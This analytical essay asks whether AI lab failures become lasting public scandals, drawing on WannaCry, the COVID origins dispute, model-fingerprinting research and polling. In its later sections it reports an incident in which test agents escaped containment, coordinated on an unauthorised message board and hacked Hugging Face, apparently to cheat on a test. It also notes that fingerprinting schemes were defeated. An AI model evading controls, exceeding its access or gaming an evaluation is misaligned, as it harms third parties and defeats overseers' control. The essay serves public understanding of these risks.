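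This is largely right. The deaths made the question important, and the case cannot refute the premise that lasting attention needs visible victims. But it is some evidence against the later premise, that nothing else can sustain a story. COVID-19 deaths had fallen far below their peak by 2023, while the political fight was growing. Congress was more interested in the question in 2026 than in 2022, and the deaths do not explain that increase.

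The virus certainly killed these people, but nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory. Many Americans were angry about a leak without proof that one had happened. Strong suspicion apparently provoked anger as effectively as the clear link to a laboratory did in Janet Parker's case. Similarly, if a large cyberattack followed a known theft of weights, people might blame the stolen model even if the attackers had used another one.

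### A foreign model under suspicion

The closest AI equivalent would be a foreign model that people suspected was built on stolen weights. Suppose an American lab restricts a new model because it is good at breaking into computer systems. Three weeks later, a Chinese company offers a model of about the same ability, when catching up usually takes several months. Its answers share some of the American model's quirks. The company provides access only through its own servers, so outsiders cannot examine the weights, and it refuses to release its training records.

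The company might have built the model itself, distilled the American one through ordinary accounts, or started from a stolen copy. Comparing the two sets of weights could help settle the matter, but neither company would want to show its weights to investigators the other trusted. American intelligence agencies might reach different conclusions, each with low confidence, and keep the reasons secret.

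A Republican administration opposed to strict AI rules would gain most from blaming the Chinese government for the theft. It could respond with sanctions and tighter limits on chip exports without putting new requirements on American companies. It could also claim that the export limits had been working, because China had to steal a model it could not build itself. Democrats in opposition would gain more from blaming a careless lab and an administration that had refused to regulate it, and they could draw on the questions already raised in Khanna's letters. If a Democrat were president, Republicans could make much the same charge, as they did against Clinton over Los Alamos.

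The lab that lost the weights might prefer to believe that the Chinese company had distilled its model rather than stolen it, because that would mean nobody had broken in. American businesses that depend on Chinese models would want to believe that the company had developed its model independently.

These positions are less settled than the ones on COVID-19, because the parties have not divided neatly over AI. Much could depend on who made the accusation first. If a president announced a theft without evidence, his opponents might dismiss the idea and then find it hard to take up later. If researchers at the lab raised it first, both parties could accept the claim and argue about who was to blame.

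If nobody died, such a dispute would probably stay in Washington and the technology press, but it could last for years, especially if the lab handled the first weeks badly. A company under pressure might publicly dismiss talk of a theft as a conspiracy theory while its engineers were still checking the logs. If the engineers' messages later became public and showed that they had thought a theft likely, Congress could investigate the denial even if nobody ever established where the Chinese model came from.

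## When stolen code causes harm later

On the day a lab discovers that someone has copied its weights, the theft has not yet injured anyone. The sceptic's second premise is right about that day but does not cover the months that follow. The closest digital precedent is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) loss of hacking tools. Large numbers of victims appeared four weeks after the tools became public, yet the agency faced few consequences.

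### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The newest files dated from 2013, so the agency may have lost them about three years earlier. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

On 14 April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a set of tools for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released an update against the most dangerous of these a month before. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used one of the tools to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. NotPetya, which followed on 27 June, also demanded a ransom but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid.

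The best-documented victims of WannaCry were patients in England. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some staff went back to pen and paper. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

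After the WannaCry attack, NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at 19,494. The cancellations included 139 potential cancer referrals, according to STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack*. Nobody counted the cancelled appointments with family doctors or the diverted ambulances. The harm would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop WannaCry on the evening of the attack. A later Imperial College London study found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, though its measure was crude.

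NotPetya hit Ukraine hardest and did more financial damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and put its losses at up to $300 million, while the drug company Merck lost hundreds of millions. The usual rough estimate of the total is $10 billion, which InsideHook took from the journalist Andy Greenberg. Fortune (2018) quoted the White House press secretary as calling NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history".

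### Who took the blame

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the attackers had used code stolen from the NSA and that the American government shared responsibility for the attack. He compared the theft to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" and urged governments to report software flaws instead of hoarding them. Google's owner, Alphabet, and Facebook declined to comment on his statement, according to Fortune (2017).

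Smith had an interest in spreading the blame, because the flaw was in Microsoft's product. He accepted that technology companies had the first responsibility, but pointed out that customers had had two months to install the update. Vladimir Putin soon cited Microsoft when he blamed American intelligence for WannaCry. NotPetya followed six weeks later, and Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia in February 2018.

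The White House responded to criticism of the NSA by saying the agency had not built the ransom program. In December 2017 the administration publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer.

In Britain much of the criticism fell on the NHS and the government. A general election was less than four weeks away, and Labour accused the Conservatives of neglecting hospital computers. In October the National Audit Office published better evidence for this charge. Two official reviews had warned the Department of Health about cyberattacks in July 2016, but it did not formally respond until a year later. Inspectors assessed security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that was out of date or lacked the update. The head of the audit office told the department and the health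 service to "get their act together", STV News reported.

Official blame also affected who paid. Merck's insurers refused to cover its NotPetya losses, arguing that a Russian attack was an act of war. New Jersey's courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

### What happened to the NSA

A House committee held a hearing on WannaCry in June 2017, but it was mainly about defending government computers. Senators from both parties proposed a law on when agencies may keep software flaws secret. The bill did not pass, though the White House published its own rules that November. Those rules did nothing to protect the NSA's tools from another theft.

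The NSA does not appear to have publicly dismissed anyone over the theft. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, stayed until he retired in 2018, although the *Washington Post* had reported in November 2016, months before WannaCry, that two of his superiors wanted him removed, partly because of security failures. Prosecutors won convictions against a contractor and an employee for taking secret material home, but did not charge either with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

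The NSA's part stayed in the news on and off for about two years, mostly in the technology press and national newspapers. The *New York Times* published a long investigation of the breach in November 2017 and reported in May 2019 that one of the stolen tools had played a part in a ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore. A Maryland congressman said the NSA had told him there was no evidence of this, and an NSA official objected that network administrators had been able to install the update for two years.

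WannaCry also competed with bigger news in Washington. President Trump fired FBI director James Comey three days before the attack, and five days after it the Justice Department appointed a special counsel to investigate Russian interference. The best-known victims were British, so they could not vote against anyone responsible for the NSA. The agency said very little, as intelligence agencies usually do.

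A lab would have less protection than the NSA did. Members of Congress could question its executives in public, and injured people could sue it. It would also lack the excuse that helped the NSA most, because no software update protects everyone against a stolen model. The nearest equivalent to an update would be to let hospitals and software companies use the model to find their own weaknesses before the thief did. A hospital that ignored the offer would share the blame, much as unpatched hospitals did in 2017.

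### Tracing an attack to a stolen model

WannaCry contained the stolen code, so analysts could compare it with what the Shadow Brokers had published. But a stolen model stays on the attacker's computer, so the victim sees only what it produced, such as a fraudulent email, a program or a record of the commands it ran.

To blame an attack on a lab's stolen weights, investigators would have to show that the attackers used that lab's model and that they ran it from a stolen copy. Criminals often use closed models through access keys stolen from paying customers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an underground service, Jet Night, that resells such access for about $60 a month. An attacker could use a lab's model this way without having the stolen weights.

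The lab's own records might show whether the attackers used a stolen copy. If the records contain the attackers' requests, the model ran on the lab's servers. Otherwise, a stolen copy becomes more likely. Labs also learn of misuse from such records. Anthropic's oversight of its closed system helped reveal that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

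Nobody seems to have publicly linked a later attack to the partly built models that hackers accessed at Fireworks AI. There may have been no such attack, or nobody may have been able to trace one to those models.

The clearest evidence would be a seized computer with the weights on it. If the thief had not changed them, investigators could check that they were identical to the lab's copy. If he had trained the model further, they would need a fingerprint, a trait of the original model that is still detectable after more training.

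### How model fingerprints work

A model fingerprint is a measurable feature that a model passes on to versions built from it and that unrelated models lack. Some methods of checking for a fingerprint examine the weights or the model's internal workings, so the investigator needs the suspect model's files. For other methods, the investigator only needs to ask the suspect model questions.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared several methods of the first kind. The table gives their results for five models that developers built by further training Meta's Llama 2. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from.

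| Model built on Llama 2 | Further training, in tokens | Direct comparison of weights | Comparison that ignores the order of the weights | Tang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

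The similarity between a stolen model's weights and the original's fades only after a great deal of further training. Code Llama's training added 500 billion tokens to the 2 trillion used for Llama 2. Few thieves could afford to train a frontier model further by the same proportion.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Tang and colleagues' own method measures how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of the text, rather than comparing weights. In their main test, it correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. An older method, which compares the representations themselves, also identified all the related pairs but wrongly labeled every unrelated pair as related. Models that learn from similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, so a careless expert could blame the wrong lab.

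If investigators can only query the suspect model, they can check whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to do this with multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. In one illustration with 40 such questions, a related model gave the original's answer 39 times and an unrelated one 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method caught 87.8% of related models and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

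That error rate is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a lab tests 100 criminal chatbots and exactly one of them runs on its stolen model:

- Expected correct matches: 1 × 87.8% = 0.88
- Expected false matches: 99 × 1% = 0.99
- Chance that a given match is correct: 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.99) = about 47%.

A match would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the lab would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

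Language models memorize text from late in their training better than text from earlier, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this to test where a model came from. If a suspect model predicts text better the later that text appeared in the lab's training run, it probably descends from the lab's model. The test also gives the exact probability of so strong a match arising by chance. That probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 retrained models tested.

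The same researchers had more trouble when they had only a model's text. One of their tests needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most attackers would leave behind. Another could work with a few hundred, but the developer had to retrain part of its own model repeatedly. That test was also weaker if someone had trained the suspect model further.

It may be easier to identify which model wrote a program than which wrote a piece of prose. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy in telling which of five models wrote a C program. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy among 20 models for JavaScript, but warns that the task could become harder if models grow more alike. In both studies the software chose from a fixed list of models, whereas a real attacker might have used a model not on the list or written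 the program himself.

A lab can also plant a fingerprint in advance by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. *KinGuard* (2026) found that ordinary further training completely erased one such fingerprint, and *EverTracer* (2025) measured a success rate close to 0% for another. Both papers propose designs that last longer.

Most of these tests used small open models and ordinary retraining, and researchers usually tested their own methods. A thief who expected an investigation would be harder to catch. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Tang and colleagues' method withstood a deliberate attempt to evade it, but only they seem to have tried to evade it so far.

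### Why a lab might dispute the link

Fingerprinting research usually assumes that the owner wants to prove that someone is using its model. After a harmful attack, the lab might prefer not to know whether its model was involved. It would also hold much of the evidence, including the original weights, the access records and the order of the training data, so a court or regulator might have to require it to share that evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to reveal their training data because of copyright, and suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

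The lab would have several plausible defenses. The attackers might have used a stolen customer account, an unrelated model that writes similar code, or another company's model distilled from the lab's, which could have picked up some of the same mistakes. Even if the lab conceded that its weights were involved, it could argue that skilled criminals would have managed without them. As with the origin of COVID-19, neither side may ever be able to prove its case.

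### One stolen model and three attacks

In this hypothetical case, a thief copies a model that its developer has restricted because it is good at breaking into computers. The lab announces the theft within days. Criminals later use the model to shut down a chain of American hospitals for a week, which cancels 20,000 appointments. The harm is the same in each version below.

Suppose the hospitals are attacked one month after the theft, and police find weights identical to the lab's on the attackers' server. No open-weight model is as capable. People would blame the criminals most, but they would blame the lab almost as much, and its own warnings about the model would be the best evidence against it. There would be no update that the lab could blame the hospitals for not installing. Patients could describe their cancelled operations on television, and members of Congress could summon the chief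 executive the same week. This version is the most likely to become a scandal for the lab, unless it had spent the month helping hospitals protect themselves.

**After a year, with a disputed link.** Suppose open models have still not caught up, so only the delay and the evidence differ. Investigators have some fraudulent emails and one program, which an expert attributes to the lab's model with moderate confidence. The lab suggests that the attackers used a stolen account. Most coverage would be about the patients and the criminals, with the lab's denial further down. People who already distrusted the lab would probably believe the expert, as some believed that the NSA's tool had been used in Baltimore. The lab's position would get much worse if it refused to let anyone check its records. The hospitals would also face harder questions than in the first version, because they would have had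 a year to prepare.

Suppose a cyberattack forces hospitals to cancel operations eight months after a lab's model weights were stolen, and police find the weights on the attackers' server. By then, anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as good. The lab can say that the attack would have happened anyway. This is a strong defence against the claim that the theft caused the attack, and politicians might blame the developers of open models instead. It is a weak excuse for poor security, though, because the lab could not have known that the thief would wait until an equal model was available. Patients might not care what the criminals could have downloaded, because they used the stolen model. The lab would probably still be criticised for carelessness, but fewer people would hold it responsible for the cancelled operations.

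In practice the last two versions would probably coincide. Open models tend to catch up within months, so a lab accused after a year could usually dispute the link and also point to an open model of equal strength. An attack in the first few months would threaten its reputation much more. Delay would help the lab less if it had kept the theft secret, because the hospitals could say they would have used the year to prepare if they had known.

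## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and its aftermath

The NSA's stolen tools became a public problem when English hospitals started turning patients away. OpenAI's serious security failure in July 2026 is not known to have hurt anyone, yet reporters and politicians were still bringing it up in October. It was a containment failure rather than a theft, since no weights left the company. It is still the best recent test of the sceptic's argument, because OpenAI is famous, most of the facts came out within weeks, and pollsters were already asking Americans about AI.

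### What happened in July

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into some of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this.

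The agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend a total of six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) says in a shorter post with the same title that about 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*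 (2026). The news agency AFP reported that nearly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face took three days to find the intruders and several more hours to remove them. According to Sofokleous10's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news report, Hugging Face's staff then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, and the models had also got into four other platforms. The breach did cause harm, but to a technology company and some of its engineers, who were left exhausted.

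Some security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, according to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). That may be a fair criticism of Hugging Face's defences, but it does less to excuse OpenAI, because people were alarmed that the agents had attacked another company without being told to.

### From the first disclosure to the election

On 16 July, Hugging Face said publicly that someone using a powerful autonomous AI had broken in, and that it had told the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, in a statement titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had noticed the escape only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it.

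According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Anthropic could no longer claim that only less careful rivals had this problem.

On 2 August CBS News published a *Face the Nation* interview in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026)). On 5 August OpenAI told a security conference about the secret message board. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside researchers published their 91-page report.

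The most damaging admission came in OpenAI's report, which said that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI (2026) also stated that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company was trying to reassure customers, but a critic could ask why it had tested a more dangerous model without those safeguards, and the public could understand that question without knowing anything about hacking.

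OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to investigate only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they could not say much about what the company had missed in May and June. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR later called for independent investigations of such incidents, in which researchers could rerun the models, interview staff and read complete records (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

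In September the breach became part of a larger argument about the dangers of AI. An Anthropic researcher publicly quit because he thought AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control its pace, and Sam Altman agreed.

OpenAI also slowed its own work. In August, Axios reported that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India traced it to a new lapse on 20 September. OpenAI then cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety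 concerns and postponed listing its shares, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

By October, reporters could treat the July attack as one of a series. Pointer's article mentioned incidents in which agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. Cathedral's test of Anthropic followed later that month, and the second break-in at Fireworks AI came in November. These later stories helped keep lab security in the news but gave readers less reason to remember Hugging Face in particular.

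### What officials did about it

Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the letter to Meta about LLaMA, opened an inquiry into the breach in September, Axios reported. California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents far more often than it had publicly admitted. This was a scandal by Thompson's definition, because officials were publicly condemning the company and demanding that it answer for breaking a norm.

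The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, is weaker evidence. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the breach cannot have caused it, though it may have changed what the investigators asked.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside reviews, but the White House did not impose any rules. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he described the accord as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Members of both parties had proposed laws, but Congress was in recess before the elections and none was likely to pass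 soon.

By then, the most serious known consequences for OpenAI were its own decisions to delay products and a share sale. It may have made those decisions partly to avoid harsher government action. After the CDC's lapses in 2014, by contrast, the White House could order government laboratories to stop work.

### What the polls can show

No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they had heard of the breach. The closest is an Economist/YouGov survey conducted from 25 to 27 July, a few days after OpenAI's announcement. YouGov (2026) published results on the pace of AI, nuclear energy in Saudi Arabia and the new name for the Department of Defense, but none on the agents that carried out the breach.

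The alternative is to compare answers to general questions about AI from before and after July. Two pollsters asked much the same question before and after the breach.

| Question | Before the breach | After OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI make ethical decisions? (Economist/YouGov) | About 75% doubted it, 29 May–1 June, 1,604 adult citizens | 73% did not trust it to, 25–27 July, 1,559 adult citizens |
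| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% more harm, 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | 53% more harm, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults |

The earlier figures come from *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) and *Quinnipiac Poll* (Newsmax, 2026). Neither change is large enough to be meaningful. Quinnipiac's figure had risen from 44% to 55% in the year before March, so opinion on this question can change substantially, but it did not visibly change over the summer of the breach.

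In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking the question in March. The margin of error was 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the July breach, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of September's warnings than of the breach itself.

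Polls about the speed of AI show a similar result, though their wording varies. Before the breach, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In late July, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. After two more months of disclosures, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, between 24 and 28 September that it was developing "too fast".

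These questions would miss some kinds of alarm. A person frightened by the breach could still expect AI to be useful at home. Someone who thought in May that AI was moving too fast could feel much more strongly about it in September and still give the same answer. So while the polls can rule out a large swing in general opinion, they can't show that people ignored the breach.

Pollsters asked more specific questions in the autumn, but there is no earlier figure to compare the results with. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. The breach is an obvious possible reason for the concern about hacking, but people have worried about hackers for decades, and some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary criminals using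 AI tools.

On 25 September, YouGov asked people in Britain how confident they were that AI companies could control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data (YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026)). The question combines two risks, an agent escaping control and a criminal misusing a model, so someone worried about only one would have had trouble answering.

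The best evidence of wide awareness is about the industry's response. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how much news they follow, and it was much easier to say yes to this question than to Pew's 2014 question about following the Ebola story "very closely". Even if the true figure was half as high, millions of people outside the technology press had heard that AI companies were worried about their own products.

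### AI at the midterm elections

The breach does not appear to have made AI security a leading concern for voters in the November midterms. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top issues in a Gallup poll. Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters about 11 issues between 1 and 19 October. Half of them called the economy extremely important to their vote, and the same share said so of healthcare, while climate change came last at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

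Gallup's figure for the construction of AI data centres was 30%, barely ahead of its figure for climate change.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an Associated Press-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October. It found that 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the Iran war. That is a large share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. But respondents could name many issues, and those who named AI may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

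Fear of losing jobs is a serious rival explanation for concern about AI in general. In September Gallup reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota. He brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

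On election day, AI mattered to voters mostly because of data centres. These were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns. Asked to pick the single most important issue from a list, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

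Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". This supports the sceptic, because people can see and hear a data centre and oppose it at a council meeting, but they can do little about agents that broke into a company most of them had never heard of. But CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres. Distrust of the labs may have led some people to vote against data centres, though no poll shows how much of that distrust came from the breach.

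### Why the story lasted

The breach stayed in the news for at least three months, probably mainly because new details kept coming out. Hugging Face had its own records and went public before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not choose when the story began. Disclosures about the other four platforms, the message board and the missed warnings followed on different days, and each made OpenAI look a little worse. Each release of government records similarly gave reporters new material on the origin of COVID-19.

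The idea of an AI acting by itself also drew public interest. A human hacker who reached the same systems would have interested few people outside the security business, but Sofokleous10 described worldwide concern and talk of an AI running wild. *The Terminator* had already given people a picture of it, as *The China Syndrome* did for Three Mile Island. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 people a week earlier found the same order, although most respondents worried about both (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

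People close to the case also described it as a sign of worse to come, which is what Slovic meant by signal value. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view it was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Axios used the same phrase. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that better security would not have been enough because the models were pursuing something their developers did not want. That conclusion made it hard to accuse outside critics of exaggerating.

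The calls for a slowdown are harder to attribute to the breach. They reached more people than the technical reports could have and drew most of the attention in September. But the people making them had worried about AI for years, and many would probably have spoken up eventually without the breach. The breach may have given them a ready example for an argument they already wanted to make, as the LLaMA leak did for Congress in 2023.

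Americans also disliked AI companies before July. In May, *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories of business, after adjusting for how well people knew the brands. By June about half of adults were using chatbots, yet more of them expected AI to affect them badly than well, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Nyhan's findings suggest that such dislike makes a scandal more likely, but no opposition party was well placed to use it. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

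News of the breach reached ordinary people as well as officials and specialists, but there is good evidence that it had little effect on opinion or votes. National television covered the attack, and two-thirds of Americans said they had followed the companies' later calls for a slowdown. Yet general views of AI hardly moved, voters cared more about prices, and pollsters apparently didn't think the breach was worth a question of its own. People seem to have taken it as one more reason for a distrust they already had. On 13 November YouGov was still asking Americans how trustworthy they rated the leaders of major AI companies (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)).

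### What a weight theft would have in common with it

Like the July breach, the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos in April hurt nobody and embarrassed a leading lab. Anthropic had restricted the model as dangerous, which should have made the lapse more alarming, but the incident does not seem to have led to a Senate inquiry, a lawsuit or a pause in training. Americans disliked AI companies in April as well, so dislike alone can't explain why the July scandal lasted longer. The Mythos incident probably faded sooner because the intruders were people, they built simple websites, and no other company had an attack to describe. Official concern about AI had also grown by July, which may explain part of the difference.

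A plain weight theft would meet the same dislike and probably prompt the same warnings. Security researchers would call it a sign of worse to come, and the lab's own descriptions of its model would support them. A stolen model is dangerous mainly because of what people might do with it, which is the more common of the two fears in the polls. If Quinnipiac's respondents meant what they said, a theft by criminals could worry more of them than an agent that escaped by itself.

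A lab's own executives would be much less likely to call for a slowdown after a theft than after an agent's escape. An escape suggests that the company doesn't understand what it is building, while a theft suggests that it needs better security, and perhaps help from the government against China. Employees might disagree and say so, particularly if they had warned about security beforehand, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had at OpenAI.

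The biggest difference between this breach and a weight theft is who could reveal the facts. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, had the evidence on its own servers, and announced the attack before OpenAI said anything. After a weight theft, the lab would own all the records and decide how many reports to publish and which week of records an outside investigator could examine. Unless a second company found the same intruder in its own systems, the public might learn nothing beyond the lab's first statement.
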